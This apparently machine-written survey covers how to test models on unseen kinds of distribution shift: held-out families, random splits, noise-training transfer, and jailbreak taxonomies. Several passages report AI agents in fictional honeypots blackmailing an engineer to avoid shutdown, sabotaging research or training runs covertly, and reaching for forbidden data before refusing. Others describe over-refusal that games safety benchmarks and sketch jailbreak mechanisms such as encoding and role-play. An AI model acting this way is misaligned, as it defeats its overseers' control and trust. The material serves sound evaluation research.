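# Testing robustness on unseen kinds of distribution shift: held-out families, combined shifts and generated shifts

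## What has to be told apart, and why ordinary test sets cannot do it

Distribution shift is a difference between a machine-learning model's training conditions and the conditions in which people test or use it. Models often do worse after a shift, and researchers have published many tests that measure how much worse, using photographs with added blur, scans from unfamiliar hospitals, or instructions hidden in a document that a chatbot reads. Developers can raise a model's score by training it on the same kinds of change, either on purpose or because the web is full of similar material. It is then unclear whether the model can cope with changed conditions in general or only with the changes in the tests.

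An image classifier assigns a label such as "school bus" to a photograph. Suppose a developer trains one on pictures from clear days and then uses it in fog. The correct label stays the same, but edges and contrast have faded. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a standard test for this kind of change. It applies synthetic fog and 14 other corruptions, at five strengths each, to the validation photographs of ImageNet, a large labelled collection. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) reports results for ResNet-50, a common classifier that labels about 76% of clean ImageNet photographs correctly. At the greatest corruption strength, its accuracy was 61% under changed brightness, 20% under pixelation and 10%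 under motion blur.

Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, give a definition that covers such cases. Describe each input $x$ by attributes $y^1,\dots,y^K$. One of them is the label (bus) and the rest are nuisances (weather, camera, hospital). A shift occurs when

$$p_{\text{train}}(y^1,\dots,y^K) \neq p_{\text{test}}(y^1,\dots,y^K)$$

while $p(x \mid y^1,\dots,y^K)$, the process that turns attributes into an image, stays the same. In the fog case, training gave "weather = fog" a probability of zero and the road did not.

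With language models, the shift is often in the situation the model is put in. A developer trains a model to behave safely in conversation, then gives it tools (email, a database, a code editor) and lets it work with little supervision. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure of this kind in the Claude 4 models from the AI company Anthropic. Nearly all of their harmlessness training had been chat without tools. That was enough when people mostly chatted with the models, but in fictional scenarios where Claude 4 worked as an autonomous agent, it sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid shutdown. Anthropic counts this test as a real shift from single-turn chat because it involves long stretches of tool use and the model learns only from context, while handling a company's email, that it may be replaced.

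The mismatch between what a model says and what it does can appear even within one run. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six frontier models mock tools in regulated fields such as pharmaceuticals and finance. In some runs, the model refused the request in its closing message after its tool calls had already tried to retrieve the forbidden data. They counted 219 such runs even when the system prompt told the model to check authorization before calling any tool.

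A *shift family* is a group of shifts that come from the same kind of change. ImageNet-C has four families, which are noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts. For language models, the boundaries between families are less settled. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) uses changes of scenario, domain and task format. Accuracy can also depend on how strong a shift is within one family. In *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023), the image classifiers that did best at one level of noise lost more than 10% accuracy when the noise increased only slightly.

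### Two explanations for one good score

A *published* family is one whose tests or description the developer could have trained on. A *withheld* family is one that was not in the training data, either because an experimenter removed it or because the developer has never seen it. *Patched coverage* is good behaviour on the tested families that comes from training on them or on close copies, and does not extend beyond them. *Shift generalization* is good behaviour on families that were not in the training data.

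Both hypotheses predict a low failure rate on published families. They disagree only about withheld ones. Here is an invented example:

| Invented figures | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on published families | 2% | 2% |
| Failure rate on withheld families | 3% | 30% |
| Generalization gap (withheld minus published) | 1 point | 28 points |
| Failure rate in use, if one input in ten comes from an unfamiliar family | 2.1% | 4.8% |

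Judged by the first row alone, the models are equally robust. Even ordinary use may not reveal the difference for a while. The last row shows that Model B fails only a little more than twice as often overall, because nine inputs in ten still look like the published tests. If the decisions with the most serious consequences fall in the unfamiliar tenth, the overall failure rate is the wrong measure to monitor.

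*LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) raises the same question about real image models. Developers now train these models on enormous collections of images scraped from the web, which already include blurred, noisy and badly compressed pictures, so a high ImageNet-C score may reflect exposure to the test distortions. The researchers therefore designed six distortions that should be rare even on the web. When assorted image patches ("stickers") covered parts of the object, one large model labelled 24.6% of images correctly. After the researchers fine-tuned it on the exact distortions, it labelled 67.4% correctly, while its accuracy on clean images fell only from 99.8% to 99.2%. They ran this experiment to show that the distorted images were still recognizable, so it is not evidence that any developer has fine-tuned a model this way. But a reader who saw only the 67.4% score could badly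 overestimate how well the original model handled the distortion. Exposure also does not fully explain good scores, because the best models matched or beat the best human observers on the new distortions without that fine-tuning.

### Why a random split cannot separate them

The ordinary way to test a model is to collect data, shuffle it, train on most of it and test on the rest. This catches a model that has memorized individual training items. It cannot catch patched coverage, and the reason takes one line of algebra. Suppose the data come from published families $1,\dots,K$ in proportions $w_1,\dots,w_K$, and the model fails on family $k$ at rate $e_k$. The expected failure rate on the shuffled test set is

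$$E = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k e_k .$$

The failure rate on a withheld family, $e_U$, does not affect $E$, because that family has weight zero. Models A and B get the same $E$ whether $e_U$ is 3% or 30%. A larger test set gives a more precise estimate of $E$ but no information about $e_U$. Adding items from the withheld family to the pool and reshuffling does not help either, because the retrained model has then seen that family, and its failure rate on other unseen families is still unmeasured.

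*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a small network trained to distinguish stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: classifying by shape, by the number of white pixels (moons are smaller), or by position. A randomly split test set preserves the link between position and label, so a network using any of these rules would pass the test. When the researchers moved the shapes around, the network's accuracy fell to chance, which revealed that it had learned position.

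Full-size models show the same ambiguity. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in the random seed. The standard deviation of their accuracy was about 0.1 percentage points on clean test images and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated ones. A copy's accuracy on clean images was at best a weak predictor of its accuracy on corrupted images. The researchers also trained ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease. Two had almost the same calibration (the match between stated probabilities and actual outcomes) on the four camera types in the training data, but clearly different calibration on a fifth type absent from training. Nobody had patched these models; the training data did not determine how a model should treat the new camera type, and neither did a test set from the old ones.

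A random split can greatly overstate a model's performance, though by how much depends on the field. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained classifiers to spot malicious prompts, using 18 datasets, and scored them by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one. On ordinary splits the AUC was 0.996 to 0.997. When Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn and tested on it, the pooled AUC was 0.912, which means the classifier misranked about one pair in 11 instead of about one in 250. The AUC fell partly because many of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a classifier could do well on ordinary splits by recognizing the source. For example, it could learn that text resembling an email from the Enron archive is harmless without learning anything about attacks.

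An ordinary test set can misrank models as well as overstate their performance. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) compares 112 model configurations on sensor data. Median precision was 0.992 on a random split, 0.797 across devices and 0.532 across people. Among the 83 configurations that scored above 0.95 on the random split, those with higher scores there tended to score lower on the other two splits (rank correlations of −0.56 and −0.65), so choosing the top scorer would have been worse than choosing one at random. The paper keeps the random split only as a declared upper bound on performance, which seems about right.

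### Between the two extremes

Patched coverage and shift generalization are the ends of a scale, and most real models probably sit somewhere between them. Training on many families may produce shift generalization. Wiles and colleagues allow for this in their definition of an unseen-data shift, which requires that training contain at least two values of the attribute in question. A classifier that has seen only clear skies has had no chance to learn that weather does not change the label, but one that has also seen rain and snow may learn this and apply it to fog. Kutasov and colleagues found something similar in language models. Behaviour in the agentic tests improved somewhat faster when they added tool definitions, which the model never needed, and more varied system prompts to chat-style safety training.

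Whether a model's good behaviour extends to a new family also depends on how far that family is from the training data. *Broadening the training set for alignment* gives the example of a network trained on forks with three and five tines. The network has a fair chance of recognising a fork with four. A two-tined wooden fork, lit from behind and seen from below through a glass table, is much further from its training data, and the essay considers the step from chatbot to running the world about as large. A failure rate of 3% on one withheld family is therefore evidence about families at a similar distance, but only weak evidence about remote ones.

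There is also some reason to expect safe behaviour to generalise less well than skill. In the experiments of *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026), models learned to imitate a safe teacher about as easily as an unsafe one on the training tasks, but imitating the safe teacher was considerably harder on new tasks. An evaluator should therefore not assume that a model that remains competent on unfamiliar tasks also remains cautious.

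### What the evaluator controls

The tests an evaluator can run depend on whether they control training. Fomin did, and could retrain a classifier as often as the experiment needed, so there was no doubt about which datasets each version was trained on. Li and colleagues tested models that other people had trained, so they could choose only the test and had to argue from indirect evidence that its distortions were absent from the training data.

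A customer or regulator who reads a developer's report controls neither, and depends on what the developer discloses. Kutasov and colleagues disclose, for example, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both had blackmail rates at or near zero in Anthropic's tests, but that only Sonnet 4.5 had trained on scenarios resembling the test. They also report that in situations far from its training, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5. A reader who saw only the blackmail rates would have had no grounds to prefer either model.

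Three test designs can produce the missing evidence. The first holds out whole families of shifts, either by retraining the model without them or by writing tests of a kind its developer has not seen. The second applies two or more shifts to the same test item, such as an unfamiliar language and an unfamiliar tool, because a model that handles each alone may fail on the pair. The third uses a *shift generator*, a program or language model that produces new shifted items on demand, to supply material that did not exist when training ended. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* includes a test of the third type, in which an automated auditor invents scenarios and holds a multi-turn conversation with the model.

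### Unfamiliar conditions and deliberate attackers

Fog does not look for the photograph that a classifier is most likely to get wrong. An attacker does. Hendrycks and Dietterich write the difference as two formulas for a classifier $f$. Robustness to corruptions is an average over corruptions $c$ drawn from a set $C$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\left[\,P\left(f(c(x)) = y\right)\right],$$

while adversarial robustness is a worst case over every small change $\delta$ within a budget $b$,

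$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p < b} P\left(f(x+\delta) = y\right).$$

The three designs estimate averages of the first kind unless the evaluator adds a search. A model can have a good average and a poor worst case. Model A from the invented example fails on 3% of withheld items. If an attacker tries 100 such items at random and failures are independent, the model fails at least once with probability $1 - 0.97^{100}$, or about 95%. An *adaptive* attacker, who studies each refusal and adjusts the next attempt, will usually need fewer attempts. Fomin therefore treats distribution shift and adaptive attack as separate axes and recommends checking both before deployment.

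Failure rates from a deliberate search also need to be interpreted differently. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched for harmful behaviour in simulated workplaces, refining their scenarios until some model misbehaved. In one scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro covertly sabotaged a training run in 11 of 20 attempts, while ten of the other eleven models never did so covertly. The researchers warn against ranking models by these rates because they tuned the scenario mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. A low rate for another model may mean only that nobody found the version it fails on. A test that draws its items from a shift family without regard to any model's weaknesses avoids this bias, but it misses failures that only a search would find.

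## Judging the risk: how far targeted training carries over to untested shifts

Gaps in the kinds of shift covered by training would matter little if training on one kind usually protected a model against the others. Researchers can test this by training a model on some shift families, holding out the rest, and comparing its improvement on the trained and held-out families. Early experiments used image classifiers because a program can distort a photograph in many ways without changing its label. More recent experiments use language models, and their results are more encouraging but harder to interpret.

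### Image classifiers trained on particular distortions

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch to sort photographs into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car and chair. Random guessing gives 6.25% accuracy. They trained one network on ordinary colour photographs and each of the others on photographs altered in one way, such as by blurring, rotation, reduced contrast or added noise.

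Each specialised network beat human observers by a large margin on the distortion it had trained on. On other distortions, it sometimes did slightly better than the network trained on ordinary photographs and sometimes worse. Transfer failed most strikingly between uniform noise, which shifts the brightness of every pixel by a random amount, and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. The two look much alike to a person, but a network trained on either one performed close to chance on the other.

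More variety in training did not solve the problem. Two further networks each trained on eight of the nine image types, with one of the two noises left out. Both reached high accuracy on all eight but scored 11% to 14% on the missing noise, whereas a network trained on that noise scored above 70%. Leaving out one noise therefore lowered accuracy on it by at least 56 percentage points, even though the training data included the other, similar noise.

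In the same paper, networks trained on uniform noise plus one other distortion did better than the single-distortion networks, including on a few distortions that neither group had trained on. Longer training may explain most of this gain, because these networks made 200 passes through the data instead of 100, and a network trained on uniform noise alone also improved with the extra passes. Longer training cannot explain the failure on the missing noise, because the two networks that failed also had 200 passes.

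Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) found much the same with ImageNet-C in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They trained several ResNet-50 networks on a few of its corruptions, choosing a corruption and a strength at random for each image. Robustness sometimes carried over to other corruptions, but the networks were mostly robust only to the corruptions they had trained on.

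They also asked whether robustness to synthetic corruptions carries over to natural shifts, meaning unaltered pictures that someone collected in a different way. This comparison has a trap in it. A model that is better on ordinary photographs is usually better on shifted ones too, so a higher score after the shift may only reflect a better model overall. Taori and colleagues therefore subtract the accuracy that one would expect anyway:

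$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\left(\text{acc}_{\text{standard}}(f)\right).$$

Here $\beta$ is a curve, fitted to models without special robustness training, that gives the usual shifted accuracy for a given standard accuracy. A model with $\rho = 0$ is no more robust than its standard accuracy predicts.

Their collection contained 204 models. Among those with robustness training or extra data, $\rho$ on synthetic corruptions correlated only weakly (0.24) with $\rho$ on ImageNetV2, a newly collected replica of the ImageNet test set. The correlations were higher, 0.61 and 0.52, for two sets of still frames from videos. Training on JPEG-compressed images raised a ResNet-50's accuracy by 6.3 points on one of those video sets, but corruption training did not consistently improve accuracy on the other natural shifts. Only larger and more diverse training data helped on several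 natural shifts, and it did not always help. One network trained on 300 million images had a $\rho$ of −0.23 points on ImageNetV2.

### Noise training that did help elsewhere

Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, got a different result by fine-tuning a ResNet-50 that already classified ImageNet well. They added Gaussian noise to half of the images in each batch and tuned the strength of the noise. The best standard deviation was about 0.5 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, which is stronger than any of the Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C.

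The fine-tuning included no blur, weather effects or digital artefacts, but accuracy on those families rose from 42.3% to 47.1%. Accuracy on clean images barely changed (76.1% to 75.9%). The benefit did carry over, and the table below helps show how much. Its noise column is calculated from the published averages, given that three of the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C are types of noise.

| Fine-tuning | All of ImageNet-C | Noise only (calculated) | Blur, weather and digital |
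|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.2% | about 27% | 42.3% |
| Gaussian noise at ImageNet-C's own five strengths | 49.2% | about 65% | 45.2% |
| Gaussian noise at the tuned strength of 0.5 | 49.4% | about 59% | 47.1% |

With the tuned noise, accuracy rose by about 32 points on the trained family and about 5 on the others, so roughly a seventh of the improvement carried over. The two fine-tuned models have almost the same overall benchmark score, even though the one trained at the benchmark's own noise strengths did better on noise and worse on everything else.

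The paper's best model was trained against a second, small network that learned to produce the noise most likely to make the classifier fail. Combined with training on images redrawn in different artistic styles, this raised accuracy on the non-noise corruptions to 50.6% but lowered accuracy on clean images by two points. Adversarial training does not always help, though. A ResNet-50 trained with the conventional method, which uses tiny changes computed separately for each image, scored 32.0% on the same corruptions, ten points below the model with no defence.

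Noise training may have carried over here and not in the 2018 experiments because Geirhos and colleagues used far heavier noise, as Rusak and colleagues point out. The earlier networks also started from scratch, while the later ones started from a capable classifier. Noise strength cannot fully explain the difference, because Taori and colleagues trained at ImageNet-C's own strengths and still saw little transfer. However, they corrupted every training image instead of leaving half of them clean. The results may also conflict less than they seem to. A gain of three to five points on untouched families is useful, but someone expecting the kind of improvement that direct training brings could easily call it little transfer.

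### Teaching a language model not to take the bait

The language-model experiments in *Teaching Claude Why* started from the failure described earlier, in which Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario. Kutasov and colleagues measured this kind of misbehavior with three *honeypots*, scenarios that give a model an opportunity to misbehave, here by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22% of runs across the three. It could not have learned about the scenarios in pretraining, which ended before Anthropic published them.

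The researchers first tried training on scenarios with the same structure as the test, in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. Claude generated the scenarios, and a language-model judge removed every transcript in which the AI chose the unethical option. Training on the roughly 10,000 remaining transcripts (30 million tokens, or word fragments) reduced the misbehaviour rate only to 15%.

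So targeted training may not even fix its target. The researchers reduced the rate much more by changing the responses while keeping the same type of scenario. When generating the transcripts, they gave the model an extra instruction, for example to weigh its uncertainty openly and to respect established rules, and deleted the instruction before training. The new responses were more likely to discuss why the unethical option was wrong, while the old ones had often just passed over it. The best version of this data brought the rate down to about 3%. The pattern was similar when every data set contained exactly 8,000 transcripts, so the amount of data does not explain the improvement. Expanding the improved data to about 85 million tokens brought the rate to about 1%.

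All of this data still resembled the test. The researchers then built a data set called "difficult advice" that did not. In it, a human user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. The AI has no tools to misuse, and nobody is threatening to shut it down. In one example, a cybersecurity architect for a power grid asks how much of the network automated defences should be able to affect without human approval. Claude discusses the trade-offs, suggests a tiered system, and leaves the exact limit to the people responsible for the grid.

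A model trained on three million tokens of this advice did as well on the honeypots as one trained on 85 million tokens of test-like data. On a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour, the advice-trained model had the best overall result, ahead of models trained on either the smaller or the larger test-like set. The researchers report that training on test-like scenarios did not reduce misalignment on measures held out from training. They call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

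Most of the advice data's benefit came from the content of the answers, so the result does not show that dissimilar data is better in itself. As a last step in preparing the data, Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave. When the researchers skipped that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly better than with no training. When they instead skipped an earlier step that improved the users' questions, the rate was 2%, within the margin of error of the full process.

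Training on material even further from the test also helped. When the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about well-behaved AIs, its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though they had not aimed the stories at blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefit of training on such documents persisted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness tasks. Another result suggests why ordinary safety training can fail to carry over. In a variant of the sabotage scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI had a name other than Claude, so its good conduct seems to have been tied partly to the Claude character.

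The earlier comparison of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Claude Opus 4.5 also suggests that training on test-like scenarios carries over poorly. Both Claude 4.6 models likewise misbehaved much less often than Sonnet 4.5 in situations far from its training. These released models differ in many other ways, so the controlled fine-tuning experiments are stronger evidence. Kutasov and colleagues consider targeted training sensible for a narrow problem, such as one specific jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards), but they object to training on a test that is supposed to represent a broad failure.

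The researchers acknowledge that the honeypots cover three scenarios and that the broader assessment is also finite, so neither can rule out harmful behaviour elsewhere. Most experiments used Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and the researchers have no systematic evidence about how the methods scale. They also don't fully understand why some of the methods work, and other developers may get different results.

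Two details of the method are reasons for some extra caution. The process that produced the advice data began with a summary of the behaviour the researchers were worried about, an AI taking extreme action to advance its own interests, so the data targeted the same failure as the test despite having a different form. The researchers also tried many data sets against the same honeypots, so the lowest rates may partly reflect selection. The result on the broader assessment is probably the better evidence of carry-over.

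### Optimizing one benchmark or several

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* describes experiments in which AI agents do the work of safety researchers. Each agent tries to correct one failure, such as deception or obeying instructions hidden in a document (*prompt injection*), in a small open model with two to seven billion parameters. The agent proposes a training method, trains the model for about 30 minutes and receives scores on several public benchmarks. It repeats this process for up to 48 hours. The agents know which benchmarks count but never see the test items, and a monitor blocks training data that uses or imitates those items.

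For each of ten failures, the experimenters kept back one benchmark that the agents did not know about. It had to meet two criteria:

- **Same mechanism.** The benchmark must test the failure in the form that the agents are trying to correct. A model that lies under pressure and one that lies because somebody told it to are both deceptive, but a remedy for one need not work on the other.
- **Different distribution.** The benchmark must use new scenarios, a new domain or a new task format, so that a method cannot succeed by fitting the material in the other benchmarks.

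| Failure | Benchmarks the agents optimized | Held-out benchmark | What is new in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power seeking | A set of MACHIAVELLI text-adventure games; InstrumentalEval | Other MACHIAVELLI games | Scenario |
| Hallucination | RAGTruth; LLM-AggreFact | SummEdits, on the consistency of summaries | Domain |
| Prompt injection | Open-Prompt-Injection; Tensor Trust | InjecAgent, in which the model uses tools | Domain and format |

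The first criterion makes a failure on the held-out benchmark easier to interpret, because the remedy should have applied there. But a success shows only that the method carries over to new circumstances for one mechanism, and it may do nothing about a related one. The size of the change in circumstances also varies. Moving to unseen games from the same collection is a smaller change than moving from plain text to tool use.

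Benchmarks start from different baselines, so the experimenters convert each score into the share of the available improvement, or *headroom*, that a method achieves. For benchmark $b$,

$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{\text{optimum}_b - \text{baseline}_b}.$$

The baseline is the untrained model's score and the optimum is 1. A model that goes from 0.40 to 0.70 has closed half of its headroom, and a negative value means that training made it worse. The agents try to maximize the geometric mean over $n$ benchmarks,

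$$G = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \text{closed}(b_i)\right)^{1/n},$$

which counts as zero if any benchmark fails to improve. Suppose one method closes 90%, 90% and 1% of the headroom on three benchmarks, and another closes 60% on each. Their ordinary averages are both about 60%. Their geometric means are 20% and 60%, so the agents have a strong reason to prefer the method that works everywhere.

To test whether the number of benchmarks mattered, the experimenters had one team of agents optimize a single prompt-injection benchmark. The winning method closed 70.9% of the headroom on that benchmark. It closed 2.0% on a second prompt-injection benchmark and −11.9% on a third, where the model became somewhat easier to hijack than it had been before training.

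They repeated the experiment on jailbreaks with a larger search. Three teams of eight agents each optimized for one benchmark of harmful requests, and together trained and scored 453 methods. The median agent's best method closed 69.3% of the headroom on HarmBench, 24.2% on JailbreakBench and 79.2% on StrongREJECT. The experimenters then scored each team's winning method on three refusal benchmarks the team had not optimized for. On average, these scores stayed within 0.03 of the untrained model's. For every team, one benchmark improved and two got worse.

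These results extend the worry about patched coverage. The agents used the benchmark scores only to decide which methods to keep, without training on the benchmarks or imitations of them, and still produced narrow fixes. A developer who truthfully says that a test was never in the training data may still have used it to choose among hundreds of training runs.

The jailbreak experiment also shows that a model can appear to improve by refusing more. The experimenters rejected any method that made the model refuse too many harmless requests. On HarmBench, the rejected methods closed 80.1% of the headroom and the accepted ones 28.6%; on StrongREJECT, the figures were 95.2% and 43.1%. In the worst case, the model's score for complying with harmless requests fell to 0.06, below the allowed minimum of 0.58. A model that refuses everything will look safe under any shift, so a test of carry-over has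 to include harmless requests.

The results were much better when the agents had to improve three to five benchmarks together. For all ten failures, the method with the highest score on the optimized benchmarks also beat the untrained model on the held-out one. The experimenters then applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the gains on the held-out benchmarks remained. In automated audits, where another model generates new scenarios, the trained models did better than the untrained ones for almost every failure and conversation length. The experimenters had used the held-out benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to audit and enlarge, so for those methods the audits are more reliable evidence, because no one used audit results to select anything.

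However, behaviour in the audits did not keep getting safer as benchmark scores rose. For two failures, the experimenters audited methods from different points in the ranking and scored them from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the ranking 5.4, and the winner 5.7. On prompt injection, the corresponding scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. The mid-ranked methods therefore achieved nearly all of the benefit. The benchmarks may have provided no further useful signal beyond that point, or the small models may have been close to their limit. Safety may also have kept improving slowly, since an experiment with only four audited methods per failure could be too small to detect it.

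The study also did not test whether the gains persist after extensive further training on other tasks. For all ten failures, the trained models became somewhat worse at following precise instructions, although each drop was small enough to pass the check on general ability.

### What decides carry-over

How similar two shifts look to a person is a poor guide to whether training on one will help with the other. Uniform and salt-and-pepper noise look alike, but training on one did nothing for the other. Training on advice to a power company, however, greatly reduced blackmail in a very different-looking scenario where the AI was tempted to blackmail an engineer. A plausible explanation is that training carries over when the model learns something that also works in the new case. A network can learn to undo the statistics of one kind of noise, which is useless against another, while a reason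 not to subvert oversight applies whether the AI is giving advice or acting. No one examined the models' internals in these experiments to confirm this. The next section covers ways to measure the similarity between shifts that do not rely on appearance.

The evidence on variety seems mixed. Training on eight image types did not protect a network against a ninth, while training on three to five benchmarks was enough for language models to improve on another. Part of the reason may be that language models have already learned a great deal from pretraining, and further training only has to bring it out. The held-out benchmarks were also chosen to share a mechanism with the optimized ones. The two studies also set different standards for success. The language models only had to beat their own scores from before the training. The image networks' accuracy of 11% to 14% was also slightly higher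 than the near-chance accuracy of a network trained on clean photographs, but it counts as a failure because direct training reached 70%. A claim that a method "generalizes" is therefore unclear unless it specifies which of these comparisons the method passed.

The details of the training matter at least as much as the choice of family. Training on Gaussian noise carried over better at one strength than at a range of others, and training on the same kind of honeypot scenario left misbehaviour at 15% or 3% depending on how the responses were written. Training on family X therefore does not protect against family Y at a fixed rate, and an evaluator cannot work out the risk from a list of the training data's contents.

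The score on the trained family also can't show how far the improvement carries over to other families. The two noise-trained classifiers, and the advice-trained and honeypot-trained versions of Claude, are real counterparts of the invented Models A and B. If a developer has trained on a single test, or used one to choose between methods, it is safer to assume that little of the improvement extends beyond that test until someone has measured the model on families used for neither purpose.

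## Sorting shifts into families

An evaluator who wants to withhold a shift family first has to decide which shifts belong to it, and a bad decision can invalidate the test. If the withheld family closely resembles one that stays in training, a model that has only learned to handle the shifts it trained on will do well and appear to generalize. If the withheld shift changes the task itself, so that the original answer is no longer correct or nobody could work out the right one, failure is not evidence of poor robustness.

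Sorting shifts by name can leave a shift in training that closely resembles the held-out one. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, and tested them on motion blur, which none of the training sets contained. Classifiers trained on colour changes did no better than one trained on clean images, but those trained on geometric changes did much better. The geometric training images included several shifted copies of a picture laid over each other, which looks a lot like blur. An evaluator who had removed everything called "blur" from training would have counted the improvement as generalization to an unseen shift.

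To avoid the second mistake, Li and colleagues designed the LAION-C distortions to change the images, $P(X)$, but not the correct label for a given image, $P(Y \mid X)$. Besides the fine-tuning check described earlier, they had 19 people classify distorted images in 11,400 laboratory trials. They set the strongest level of each distortion so that either people or a standard vision model could only guess, though an evaluator can learn little from a model's failure on images where people can only guess.

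### Five places to draw the line

Tests of language models can group items in at least five ways, and the same pool of items gives a different test under each.

| Line drawn by | Example of a withheld family | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism of change | All requests hidden by an encoding | Two mechanisms with different names may work alike |
| Source dataset | Everything from one collection | Other collections may contain the same attacks |
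| Topic | All medical requests | The same tricks stay in training on other topics |
| Format | All instructions inside emails | New formats can carry familiar content |
| Intended harm | All requests that threaten privacy | The same tricks stay in training for other harms |

Source datasets are the most convenient, since every item already has a source label. But one collection can differ from the rest in style, topic and label balance all at once, which makes a failure hard to explain. (The next section compares withholding one dataset with withholding a whole category.)

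There is a good case for sorting attacks by mechanism. In *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, written on behalf of MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) argue that categories based on harm are too coarse because an encoded request and a role-play request can get the same label. Someone reading the results then can't tell which defence failed. Topic and harm are still the right categories for testing whether a model's caution extends to a new subject.

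The taxonomy has four top-level families. Perturbation changes the wording or spelling of a request but keeps its meaning. Encoding Abuse hides the request in another representation. Overt Carriers use open devices such as role-play or an instruction to ignore the rules, and Composition & Ordering depends on how the pieces of a prompt fit together. Each prompt goes into exactly one lowest-level category, according to its dominant mechanism, and each branch point in the tree uses a single criterion. These rules matter even more for a held-out test than for an ordinary benchmark, because if a prompt fits two categories, one annotator may put it in the withheld family while another leaves a near-copy in the training data.

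Other taxonomies group jailbreaks differently. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) has seven families, with separate ones for fictional scenarios, persuasion and overloading the model's attention. It also includes data poisoning, which MLCommons leaves out because it happens during training. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) sorts attacks by the weakness they exploit. Its groups include "mismatched generalization", where a model understands an input that its safety training did not cover, and "competing objectives", where goals such as following instructions and avoiding harm conflict. A claim to have held out "a family of jailbreaks" is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator names the taxonomy.

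### Rows, columns and cells

An evaluator does not have to choose between mechanism and harm. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, treat them as separate axes. They took 24 harmful requests for each of 11 hazards, such as privacy violations and violent crime, and sent them to eight open-weight models both plainly and after applying jailbreak techniques. The taxonomy divides those techniques into eight categories below the four families. With categories as rows and hazards as columns, the grid has 88 cells and permits three kinds of holdout:

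- **A row.** Remove role-play attacks for every hazard, then test on them. This measures whether the model's caution extends to a new technique.
- **A column.** Remove all privacy requests, plain or disguised, then test on them. This measures whether it extends to a new subject.
- **A cell.** Remove only role-play attacks about privacy. The model still trains on role-play about other hazards and on privacy requests in other disguises, so it only has to combine two things it knows.

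Holding out a single cell is usually the easiest test to pass and gives the weakest evidence about unseen kinds of shift. For a harder test than holding out a cell, a row or a column alone, an evaluator can hold out both a row and a column and test on the cell where they cross.

MLCommons did not retrain any models, so it did not run these holdouts itself. It reports results by hazard and by attack category, but not for each cell of its grid. Under attack, the average rate of unsafe responses ranged from 14.8% to 22.7% across hazards and from 12.0% to 35.7% across attack categories. The attack category seems to have mattered more than the hazard, which is a reason to withhold rows. However, the automated judge flagged 37.9% of safe responses as unsafe and missed 16.4% of unsafe ones, and its errors may vary between attacks.

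The benchmark also illustrates how a shift can unintentionally change the task. Encoding attacks were among the least successful, but Maple and colleagues point out that some models may have been unable to decode the request. Their harmless responses would then be unrelated to safety, and a more capable model might decode the request and comply. Three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than to the plain requests, and the results do not establish why.

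MLCommons keeps the exact prompts secret so that developers cannot train on them. However, it took its techniques from published research, practitioner reports and community submissions, so a developer who has read the same literature will already know the families the prompts belong to.

### New features and broken associations

Two families can also differ in whether the test data have features that the training data lacked or pair familiar features with different labels. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2022) calls the first *diversity shift* and the second *correlation shift*. Fog that never appeared in training is a diversity shift. The network that learned to tell stars from moons by their position failed under a correlation shift, because the researchers broke the link between position and shape.

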